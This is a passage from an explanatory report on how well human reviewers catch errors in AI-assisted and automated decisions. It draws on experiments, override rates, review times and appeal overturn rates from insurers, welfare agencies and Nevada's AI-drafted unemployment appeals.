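Officials may also follow advice selectively. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) report three experiments in the Netherlands in which people made decisions about teachers' contracts after seeing predictions of the teachers' performance. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's. In the second experiment, with 904 people, they were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, didn't find this pattern. Alon-Barkat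 and Busuioc suspect that a recent scandal had made the civil servants careful. The Dutch tax authority had falsely accused thousands of parents of benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm.

The first result was reported as no evidence of automation bias, but it compares two sources of advice, and people could rely too heavily on both. For an appeal, it suggests that replacing the machine's recommendation with a colleague's would not make the reviewer more independent. Selective adherence, where it occurs, is harder to detect than general deference, because a reviewer could overrule the tool fairly often and still accept its mistakes about one group of people.

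### Judging first and seeing the AI afterwards

If seeing the AI's answer influences reviewers, they could be asked to decide first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by showing 199 people pictures of meals and asking them to replace the highest-carbohydrate ingredient. Some people had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the AI's answer and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy thinking hard, so the method may be least effective for the reviewers who most need it.

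Choosing a substitute for rice is a long way from reviewing a refusal. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, came closer. In the first of two experiments, 150 Spanish adults read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A supposed AI system gave the wrong assessment, either before or after the participants had given their own. Wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw it first. The file contradicted the machine here, as it does in Ellen's appeal, but it did so far more plainly than a single scanned page would. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. (In an earlier experiment by Green and Chen on predicting defendants' behaviour, people were likewise most accurate when they judged before seeing the algorithm's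 figure and could then revise.)

Results differ when the AI is usually right. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors difficult diagnostic cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to work as a collaborator. Some doctors used it from the start and others answered first. Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% if they consulted it second and 85% if they consulted it first. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but doctors who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient.

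This is consistent with the findings of Agudo and colleagues. GPT-4 alone scored higher than the doctors in either group, so anything that made them less willing to follow it would tend to lower their scores. The experiment had no planted errors, so it couldn't show how much judging first would help when the AI was wrong.

Doctors who judged a case before seeing the AI's output took about a minute longer, on cases that took ten or eleven minutes. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the procedure, which raised it to 92 seconds, or about 15%. That extra time would add up for an insurer with hundreds of thousands of appeals. Of the doctors who saw the AI first, 96% enjoyed working with it, as did 98% of those who saw it second. However, these doctors had volunteered for a study of AI, and each tried only one of the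 two orders.

Everett and colleagues also found that the doctor's diagnoses could influence the AI's, even though they had told GPT-4 to analyse the case for itself before considering what the doctor had written. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had not. A reviewer who gives a chatbot a provisional conclusion and asks for a second opinion may therefore get the same conclusion back. If the reviewer pastes in the insurer's refusal letter, the chatbot could well repeat the insurer's conclusion. A tool meant to give a separate view should receive the file without anyone's conclusion attached.

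In a more recent study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. The doctors then saw an answer from an AI assistant, with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

In 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. The doctors abandoned their correct answer in 17 of these. They did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought one of the linked sources supported the AI, compared with 2 of the 25 where no source seemed to support it.

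This result complicates the encouraging finding about links in the default-judgment study. Those links led to the case file, where a student could check whether the date was right. The links in this study led to general medical literature, which can be accurate without showing that the answer is right for a particular patient. Similarly, an insurer's tool could link to the six-week physiotherapy rule in Ellen's plan and describe the rule correctly, but the link wouldn't show a reviewer that Ellen had done eight weeks.

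Judging first therefore keeps a reviewer's first judgement independent of the AI, but not the final one. If reviewers can change their answers after seeing the AI's, with no record of the first, some correct answers will be lost. An organisation could record the first answer and send disagreements to another person, much like the hybrid confirmation tree. In Chanda and colleagues' study, that would have kept all 48 correct answers for someone else to consider. It would also have sent at least 219 of the 736 decisions (30%) to a third opinion, since doctors were wrong when the AI was right far more often than the reverse. Colorado's ban keeps a new AI recommendation out of the review entirely, so it can't lead reviewers to abandon correct answers, but the doctors' 110 corrections would be lost too.

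### Second readers who know the first result

In medicine and forensic science, second experts have long checked the first expert's work, and researchers in both fields have studied whether the second expert should know what the first decided. This is close to an appeal against an AI decision, except that the first decision-maker is a person.

In Dutch breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading*, Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) studied 87,487 mammograms over two years, alternating each month between showing the second radiologist the first one's decision and hiding it. Screening found 83% of cancers when the decision was hidden and 76% when it was shown. False alarms were also more common when it was hidden, affecting 2.6% of women rather than 2.2%. In the terms used for appeals,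 hiding the first decision improved the catch rate and slightly worsened the wrongful reversal rate.

English data are less clear. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper and colleagues, 2022) used records from over a million women at 43 screening centres. Seeing that the first reader had recalled a woman for tests made second readers more likely to recall her too. But blinding was associated with slightly fewer recalls overall, not more, and there was no clear difference in the number of cancers found. One possible reason for the difference from the Dutch results is that the Dutch programme referred every woman the two readers disagreed about, whereas in the English data a further reading settled disagreements. English centres also chose whether to blind second readers, so those that did may have differed in other ways from those that didn't, which makes the English design weaker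 than the Dutch one on this point.

The best-known case of reviewers confirming a mistake happened in 2004. After bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed 191 people, the FBI searched its fingerprint database for a print from a bag of detonators. The computer returned 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner declared a match, and two more agreed, as did an independent expert whom the court appointed at the defence's request. The FBI had held Mayfield for two weeks when Spanish police matched the print to someone else.

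The US Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2006 that the examiner who verified the match already knew a colleague had made it. But the report attributed much of the error to how unusually similar the prints were. A search of millions of prints tends to turn up such lookalikes because it is designed to find close resemblances. The FBI later introduced blind verification for some cases, which removes one cause of the error, but a blinded examiner would still have faced two prints that looked alike.

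Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, found that knowing someone else's conclusion can strongly affect an examiner's judgment. They gave five experienced examiners pairs of prints that the examiners had themselves declared matches years before, but told them that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched to Mayfield. Four of the five no longer called them a match. The sample was very small, and few reviewers hear anything so dramatic about a case. More reassuringly, Ulery and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, tested 169 examiners and found that a separate examination by another participant would have caught every false match and most of the missed matches.

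Some of this applies fairly directly to appeals. An insurer could hide the system's score and reasons, the first doctor's notes and any new AI summary until the reviewer has read the file and recorded a view. But it can't hide the refusal, because people appeal only after being refused. Ellen's reviewer always knows that a person or a system has already refused, unlike a blinded radiologist, who doesn't know whether the first reader saw a tumour. Even the best blind procedure will therefore be weaker in an appeal than it was in the Dutch screening programme.

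The reviewer also has to see the original reasons at some point, because Ellen is entitled to an answer to her objections, and a reviewer who never sees those reasons can't say what was wrong with them. The reviewer could read them after recording a first view, but then there is again a risk that the reviewer will quietly change that view.

### Average accuracy and the cases the AI gets wrong

The figures from Chanda and colleagues make it possible to separate the decisions where the AI was right from those where it was wrong.

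| | Decisions | Doctor right before seeing the AI | Doctor right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| AI wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |
| All | 736 | 71% | 83% |

In 44 of the 92 decisions where the AI was wrong, the doctor had also started with a wrong answer, and none of those doctors then found the right one.

There are two reasonable ways to read this table. Someone in favour of AI tools can point to the bottom row, where the doctors made 40% fewer errors, and argue that a reviewer who refused such help would be choosing to make more mistakes. The reviewer's tool may also be right where the first decision was wrong, as it often was in the default-judgment study, and then Ellen is better off if the reviewer follows it.

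The other reading is based on the second row, which covers cases where the AI was wrong. An appeal is meant to find the cases that the first system got wrong. If the reviewer's tool makes the same mistakes, those cases fall in the second row, where more than a third of the doctors who had been right changed to a wrong answer because of the AI.

Which reading applies depends on how often the tool is wrong about the cases under review. At these rates, the tool improves accuracy if it is wrong on fewer than about 47% of them. Suppose a reviewer of wrong refusals behaved like these doctors. If the tool repeated only 20% of the first system's errors, the reviewer would catch 78% of the wrong refusals with it and 69% without it. If it repeated 90%, the reviewer would catch 39% with it and 54% without it. The earlier estimates from image questions were 70% for a tool from the same model family and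 58% for one from another. At either rate the tool would lower accuracy, though only slightly at 58%.

This calculation is rough because it assumes reviewers would behave like dermatologists answering exam-style questions, and the 47% would change with the reviewer's skill and how the tool presents its answer. Nearly all these trials also used models several generations old, such as GPT-4 and Llama 4. The calculation leaves out correct refusals, where a tool like the first system would help by preventing wrongful reversals.

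None of these experiments gave reviewers the same model that had made the contested decision. In the default-judgment study, people had made the first decision, and in the medical trials there was no earlier decision to contest. The experiments show how people respond to one wrong answer from a machine, but a reviewer who reruns Ellen's case sees the same wrong answer twice. That reviewer might follow the tool more often than these doctors did, because the second answer seems to confirm the refusal. Or, if told that both answers came from the same model, the reviewer might sensibly ignore the second. To find out, researchers could take a set of wrong and correct refusals from one model and randomly assign reviewers to work with that model, a different one, or the file alone.

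## What figures from deployed systems show

Researchers running an experiment know the right answers, so they can measure what share of errors reviewers catch. Organisations that use AI on real cases seldom know which decisions were wrong, and very few have gone back to check. They have only what their software records, such as how often staff changed an output, how long reviews took and how many appeals succeeded. These figures can show that a review was bad, but nobody can calculate the share of errors caught from them alone.

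### Override rates

The *override rate* is the share of AI outputs that a human changes before the first decision goes out. One of the lowest on record comes from Poland, where job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Niklas explains in *Profiling the unemployed* that the algorithm added up scores for 24 pieces of information, including age, disability and the person's main obstacle to finding work, chosen from 22 set answers. Clerks were supposed to treat the profile as advice. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in 2015 that clerks changed the profile in 0.58% of cases.

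Some of this was surely rubber-stamping, since many clerks treated the computer's decision as final. But Niklas found that others used the profile as part of a broader assessment, and that some adjusted it to suit the unemployed person. A clerk who did this by entering different answers would have left no override in the records. The rules also made it difficult to change someone's category, so the override rate alone can't distinguish clerks who never considered changing a profile from those who couldn't easily do so. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental habits that lead staff to over-rely on machines and neglected the setting they work in.

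An override may also have offered little benefit. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reports that fewer than 13 in every 100 registered unemployed people received a place on an employment programme in 2011, shortly before work on the algorithm began. The government withdrew the system in 2019, after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that it breached data protection standards.

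Nobody published how often the profiles were wrong, so it is impossible to say whether 0.58% was too low. Suppose, for example, that staff check 10,000 AI outputs and change 200 of them, an override rate of 2%.

| Situation | AI errors | Errors changed | Correct outputs changed | Share of errors caught | Still wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI, careful staff | 200 | 190 | 10 | 95% | 20 |
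| Poor AI, same number of good changes | 2,000 | 190 | 10 | 9.5% | 1,820 |
| Accurate AI, changes made at random | 200 | 4 | 196 | 2% | 392 |

In the first row the staff are excellent, in the second they miss nine out of ten errors, and in the third they nearly double the number of wrong outputs. A manager who saw only the 2% figure could not tell these situations apart.

The share of errors that staff correct can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. If one Polish profile in ten was wrong, the clerks corrected at most 6% of the wrong ones, but if only one in 200 was wrong, they could have corrected them all.

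Spain's VioGén system has a higher override rate but is no easier to judge. Police have used it since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the system proposes a risk level, and the level determines how much protection she gets. The Eticas Foundation, which audited the system externally in 2022, reported that officers kept the proposed level in 95% of cases. They could raise the level but not lower it, so none of the changes in the other 5% corrected a score that was too high.

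The New York Times reported in 2024 that a judicial review of 98 killings of women had found that VioGén had rated 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk. This is alarming, but it doesn't give an error rate. Most women in the system receive low ratings, so many killings would fall in that group even if the scores were fairly good. And when police protect a woman with a high rating and nothing happens to her, nobody can tell whether the rating was wrong or the protection worked. Spain's interior ministry introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, in January 2025.

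### Recruiters and the candidates they skip

An average override rate can also hide which cases human reviewers look at. *Recruitment rewired*, a report by the ICO, the British regulator, describes hiring managers who mostly looked at top-ranked candidates. Its findings come from more than 30 employers, which spoke to the ICO voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. The report concludes that many employers using automated recruitment tools are probably making solely automated decisions.

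The ICO gives the case of a manager whose screen marks each job candidate red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the decisions on green candidates as having meaningful human involvement and those on red candidates as having none, even though the same manager made both for the same job.

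A hypothetical employer with 10,000 applications for 100 jobs, a scale the regulator uses in one of its examples, illustrates how this affects an override rate. The tool marks 1,000 people green, 1,000 amber and 8,000 red. The manager overrides it to reject 300 greens and advance 100 ambers, but changes none of the reds. The overall override rate is 4%, twice the rate of the excellent staff in the table above, but it is zero for the 8,000 people marked red, who are the most likely to want a review.

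The ICO did not publish override rates, so these numbers are only an illustration. According to its *Key findings*, the ICO examined employers' processes but not outcomes, so its work can't show how many rejected candidates deserved an interview. The work was not an audit, and employers who agree to talk to a regulator may well be more careful than those who don't. The ICO found the conflict between speed and human involvement most noticeable when employers rejected people. It also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and HR staff by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% automated rejections entirely.

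Many of the employers already had a standard way to contest a hiring decision and get a human to intervene. They had not set up the specific safeguards the law requires for automated decisions, because they didn't believe they were making any.

### Review times

A very short review time is better evidence that a reviewer didn't read a case properly than a low override rate is, because reading takes time. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, an American health insurer, used a system that compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments the company would pay for. If the claim didn't match the list, the system passed it to a doctor to refuse. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting a batch of 50 took about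 ten seconds.

Nobody can open a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors did not examine the cases individually. Their refusals could still be correct, because a plan may not cover a test for a certain diagnosis. But a doctor who spends a second on a claim can't notice that someone entered the wrong diagnosis. Cigna described the process as simple code-matching that involved no AI and took place after treatment. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and in 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead.

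The figure covers first decisions, so it doesn't directly measure how long Cigna's doctors spent on appeals. A longer time would also be weaker evidence than a short one, because someone who spends 20 minutes on a case may be reading the file, reading a long AI summary of it, or answering the phone.

American insurers now publish how long patients wait for a response to a prior authorisation request, but these figures don't show how much of that time a reviewer spent on it. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts the median wait for ordinary requests at about a day. A nurse could have spent a minute of that day on the request, or many hours.

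### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without an investigator

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency is a rare example of an agency that rechecked its own fraud findings. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraudulently claiming benefits. MiDAS issued some findings alone; in other cases, it started the case and then referred it to an investigator. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results of a staff review of 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed.

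| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Reversed on review | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Both together | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The error rate was about half as high in cases with human involvement. The investigators may have reduced it, but the table can't prove that, because the agency did not refer cases to them at random and the two groups may have differed from the start. If investigators tended to get the cases with more evidence of fraud, their findings would have held up better even if they had added nothing. The review also left out everyone who had appealed, who may have included the people with the clearest complaints about an investigator.

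Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. For example, someone might earn $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lose the job and then claim benefits. Averaging spreads the money over all 13 weeks at $500 a week, so the person appears to have hidden earnings while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging.

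A staff member was involved in every one of those cases, and the faulty method still produced a fraud finding. The method was the agency's own rule, so an investigator who had plenty of time and hadn't seen the computer's finding would have made the same mistake by following the rule. Shared errors like this limit a reviewer's catch rate even when nobody defers to a computer.

The reversals also include cases other than false accusations. The agency reversed the wage-averaging cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which were often hard to get. In another 15% of reversals, staff reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5% the agency received the information after its original decision. According to the agency, most people whose findings it reversed in the full review had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud, and averaging wages can't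 show intent.

The error rate most often quoted for MiDAS is higher, at 93%. It comes from an earlier review of some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the counts as 20,965 of 22,427. The later 85% is the better figure for findings the computer made alone because it covers far more cases, but the agency's categories seem to have shifted. The agency counted roughly 28,000 cases with staff involvement in May 2017 and only 22,589 by August.

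In August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting its computer system, MiDAS, decide fraud cases alone, and in 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. People it had accused also brought a class action, and the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of a $20 million settlement. The agency said in *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023) that it had hired the consultancy Deloitte to replace MiDAS. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that the replacement went live on 9 November 2026. State officials say the new system will automate routine work so that staff can spend more time on complex claims.

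### Appeals against American health insurers

The *overturn rate* is the share of appeals that change the original decision. The largest set of figures covers Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older and disabled Americans choose instead of government-run Medicare. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

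KFF collected newer figures, for 2025, from the websites of the largest insurers in several government-backed programmes. A federal rule required insurers in these programmes to post certain results online by 31 March 2026. The figures cover Medicare Advantage, Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and plans sold through the Affordable Care Act's federal marketplace.

| Type of plan | Ordinary requests refused | Appealed refusals overturned | Lowest and highest insurer |
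|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | Kaiser Permanente 40%, Centene over 90% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% | CVS 22%, UnitedHealth 81% |
| Federal marketplace | 18% | 43% | Health Care Service Corporation 16%, Centene 54% |

The 80.7% figure covers all Medicare Advantage insurers and kinds of request. The newer 67% figure covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by enrollment, so an insurer with many members and few appeals counts heavily. The drop therefore doesn't mean that appeals became harder to win.

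Automatic outside review may raise Medicare Advantage's overturn rate. If the insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, whereas patients in the other two markets must ask for an outside review. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to review the initial appeal carefully. If so, outside review can improve internal reviews even in cases that never reach the outside reviewer.

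The new data can't settle it. Current government guidance tells insurers to combine internal and external appeals into one percentage. They don't have to report how many appeals they received, so an insurer that reports 0% may have upheld every refusal or had no appeals at all. They also don't have to report each service separately. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* describes a Senate investigation which found that the largest insurers refused care after a hospital stay much more often than other services. An overall rate would hide this difference. Ellen might find no data at all, because self-funded employer plans, which cover most American workers insured through their jobs, don't publish any.

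### Overturn rates and error rates

The 81% overturn rate covers only refusals that people appealed, so it doesn't show that insurers get four refusals in five wrong. Nobody appealed 3.6 million of the refusals made in 2024, and successful appeals amounted to only about 9% of all refusals. Assuming every successful appeal exposed an error, insurers were wrong in 9% of refusals if all the unappealed ones were correct, and in 98% if all of them were incorrect. The appeals data alone are compatible with either figure.

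People who appeal differ from people who don't. They may have a stronger case, a more expensive treatment at stake, or someone to help them. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) mentions the head of a nursing home chain who helped residents appeal to continue their stays, up to 12 times, and won every time. Residents without such help may have equally good cases that never enter the statistics. In 2024, the share of refusals that people appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS, so the overturn rates of different insurers describe quite different groups of appellants.

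New evidence submitted on appeal makes overturned refusals even harder to interpret. As KFF points out, a successful appeal may mean that the insurer should have approved the request, or that the request lacked the necessary paperwork. If Ellen wins after sending her clinic's letter, the insurer will record an overturned refusal whether the software missed a letter already in her file, which would be a fault, or the letter was never there and the refusal was reasonable on the evidence available.

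Reviewers occasionally check a sample of decisions, whether or not anyone appealed them, and the error rate they find can be very different from the overturn rate on appeal. The inspector general reviewed a sample of refusals that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. The report, published in 2022, found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2019, according to KFF, people appealed 7.5% of refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals, so the overturn rate was about six times the error rate in the sample.

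That comparison favors insurers less than it seems to. Successful appeals in 2019 amounted to roughly 6% of all refusals. Even if every one of them corrected an error of the kind the inspector general was looking for, more than half of such errors went uncorrected.

In Michigan, by contrast, the overturn rate understated how often the agency was wrong. Judges changed 41% of the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016, but when the agency reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed, it reversed 70%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the judges' figure covers all kinds of unemployment case and a later period. But people had appealed only about 5,000 of nearly 68,000 fraud findings, or 7%, so most of those with a good case had never brought it. Many of them didn't see the accusation in time, because the agency had sent notices to online accounts they no longer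 checked.

So an overturn rate can be far above or far below the error rate. To find out which, someone has to review decisions that nobody complained about.

### Internal review and outside review

British disability benefits allow a comparison between internal and independent review. People who disagree with a decision about Personal Independence Payment, which helps with the extra costs of disability, must first ask the government department responsible to reconsider it. If that fails, they can appeal to a tribunal, where a judge usually sits with a doctor and someone who has experience of disability. The department has changed the award in only a minority of reconsiderations, in some years as few as one in five. Tribunals have found for the claimant in roughly two-thirds of the cases they have heard.

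Officials made the original decisions, so the gap has nothing to do with AI. One would expect such a gap if organisational independence matters a great deal. But the tribunal also has more evidence, since claimants can attend and describe what they can and can't do, and the department has long attributed many of its defeats to such new evidence. The tribunal also hears only from people who kept going after losing once. However, the department can concede a case before the hearing, which narrows the gap by removing some of the claimants most certain to win.

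The overturn rate of an outside review also depends on how many wrong refusals the internal review has already corrected. Suppose 100 people appeal and 60 of them were wrongly refused. If a good internal reviewer corrects 50 of the 60, then 50 people still have a refusal, 10 of them wrongly. A perfect outside reviewer would overturn 20% of those refusals. If a poor internal reviewer corrects only 10, then 90 refusals remain, 50 of them wrong, and the same outside reviewer would overturn 56%. A low overturn rate at the outside review could therefore mean that the internal reviewer corrected most of the errors or that both reviewers make the same mistakes.

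Online platforms show a similar gap on a much larger scale. According to the European Commission, users have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and platforms have reversed around 30% of them. Under the Digital Services Act, users can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform. The Commission says these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

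Those 1,800 people are a tiny and unusually persistent group, so the difference between 30% and 52% can't measure what independent review adds. Some of the outside decisions also don't involve a second judgement. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the settlement bodies, decides for the user by default if the platform fails to provide the disputed content. Like the Michigan findings that were overturned because an employer sent no weekly figures, these default decisions count as reversals even though nobody has established that the first decision was wrong.

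### The reviewer's own use of AI

None of these datasets records whether the person reviewing an appeal used AI, and no public dataset appears to do so case by case, though some bodies are known to use AI in appeals. The figures that American insurers must publish don't show whether AI was used at any stage. A bill before Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approved or denied with technology such as AI, but only for the first decision. In the EU's public database of moderation decisions, platforms must state whether they used automation to find a post and to decide what to do with it, but the entries don't cover what happens if the user complains.

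This omission makes changes in the overturn rate very hard to interpret. Working alone, the reviewer in the earlier catch-rate model reversed 70% of wrong refusals and 10% of correct ones. If 30 of 100 appealed refusals are wrong, this reviewer overturns 28. If the insurer then buys a tool that closely resembles its first system, and the reviewer's rates fall to 22% and 3.6%, the reviewer overturns only 9 of the 100. The insurer could publish the drop from 28% to 9% as evidence that its first decisions had improved. Without the tool, the same reviewer would have overturned 10 of the 100 even if every refusal had been correct.

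## Documented cases and surveys of reviewers who use AI

The public usually learns that a reviewer used AI because an agency announced it or because something went wrong. These cases prove that some reviewers use AI, but they can't show how often it changes the result, because nobody knows what the same reviewers would have decided without it. Surveys can't show this either, because they mostly record whether people use AI, not how it affected their decisions.

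### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada is the clearest example of a government using AI to draft decisions on appeals. People who are refused unemployment benefits there can appeal to a state employee called a referee, who holds a hearing and issues a written decision. In 2023 the state had a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals, and it began working with Google on an AI system to speed them up.

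According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), Nevada holds appeal hearings on Zoom, software transcribes them, and an AI tool compares the transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law. The tool then sends the referee a recommended decision. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* adds that the tool also reads the documents in evidence. A referee who agrees with the recommended decision signs and issues it. Under the plan as it stood in 2024, a referee who disagrees revises it, and the department investigates the discrepancy.

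In this arrangement, the referee normally hears the witnesses before the draft exists, and so may already have a view of the case. That protects claimants more than critics of the arrangement acknowledge. Ellen's reviewer has no such chance to form a view first, because her case arrives as a file with a recommendation on top. But with a draft in hand, the referee loses the discipline of having to write out the reasons.

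The plan also makes disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing, because a reviewer who disagrees has to rewrite the decision and triggers an investigation. But the investigations could give Nevada a record of when its reviewers rejected the AI's answer and why, which few agencies have.

Officials told The Nevada Independent (*Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*) that the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes and that human review could add 10 to 30 more. Without AI, a decision takes from 10 minutes to several hours. The tool could therefore save hours on a complicated case but make a simple one slower, unless the referee shortens the review. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the tool saves time only if the review is very cursory. That fits simple cases but seems too strong for complicated ones,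 where drafting takes a long time even when the referee is sure of the answer.

The state's contract with Google required 90% of the tool's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers. That figure depends on how the workers judged them. If they read each draft and decided whether it looked right, automation bias could have raised the score. If they compared it with the original decision in an old appeal, drafts that repeated past referees' mistakes would have counted as correct. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents, the same fault that kept Ellen from getting her operation. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said that staff had fixed both problems.

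In a 2025 award entry, *Transforming Public Service*, the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation claimed that the tool had cut decision times by up to 75% and made decisions more consistent. But in March 2026 the department was still testing the tool and preparing to launch it within weeks, so the 75% figure presumably came from trials rather than routine appeals.

The department has since begun using the tool, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). As of September, nobody had reviewed cases where it failed or where automation bias may have occurred. Edgar Flores, who chairs the state legislature's interim committee on government affairs, said lawmakers had heard of people who couldn't speak to a person during their appeal. He didn't say whether the new tool was responsible. The committee has asked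 for a bill on agencies' use of AI, which legislators will consider in the session that begins in February 2027. State senator Dina Neal, who proposed it, wants an audit to check the agencies' claims about how well their systems work.

For now, a claimant who suspects that the referee signed a flawed AI draft has little evidence to work with. The referee can use the tool without the claimant's consent. To show that a false statement came from the AI, the claimant would need the original draft as well as the signed decision. A lawyer at Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that the district court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. A fact that the AI invented and the referee missed could therefore survive a further appeal.

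Nevada's tool is used for appeals, but Google's tools also cover first decisions. Cape Gazette's *Delaware Department of Labor launches strategy update* describes Delaware using Google's Adjudication Assistant to work through more than 6,500 pending claims. Resultant's *Unemployment insurance modernization for resiliency in a curious job market*, a vendor's marketing page, advertises one Google tool for first decisions and a companion for appeals. A state that bought both could be using related models for the first decision and the appeal, even if different officials signed the two decisions.

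### Outside reviewers and the insurance file

In American health insurance, the evidence is mainly what NAIRO, the reviewers' trade association, said in May 2026 that its members may do. AI may sort the records, build timelines, produce a "first-pass synthesis", match the case to guidelines and check documents against each other, as long as a qualified human decides. NAIRO also wants reviewers to learn to question the AI's output, and audit trails and the reviewer's authority to override the AI to be documented for each case.

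These are sensible precautions, but preparing a case is hard to separate from deciding it. Matching Ellen's records to the guidelines means judging whether the file shows six weeks of physiotherapy, which is the question her appeal depends on. The position doesn't require the doctor to read the records before the synthesis. It is also a statement of principle, so it doesn't show how many outside reviewers work this way or how often they reject the software's output.

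NAIRO writes that AI is now used on "both sides of every coverage question", because patients and doctors use it to appeal and insurers use it to process claims. That is a reason to worry about what goes into the file. Patients have several tools for drafting appeal letters, including Fight Health Insurance, a free service that a San Francisco software engineer launched in 2024, and Claimable, which charges about $40.

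This could help someone like Ellen. A drafting tool that prompted for proof of treatment might have led her to attach the clinic's letter. A checking tool at the review organisation could then flag the contradiction between her letter and the insurer's summary, and direct the doctor to the original records.

Documents can agree because they all repeat the same error. Suppose an AI scribe mishears Ellen's surgeon and writes "no physiotherapy" in the notes of a visit. The insurer's system refuses the operation based on that note. The surgeon's office then uses a chatbot to draft an appeal from the same notes, arguing that she needs the operation despite having had no physiotherapy. Ellen's own appeal now seems to confirm the error, so the outside reviewer's software finds that all three documents agree and reports no inconsistency.

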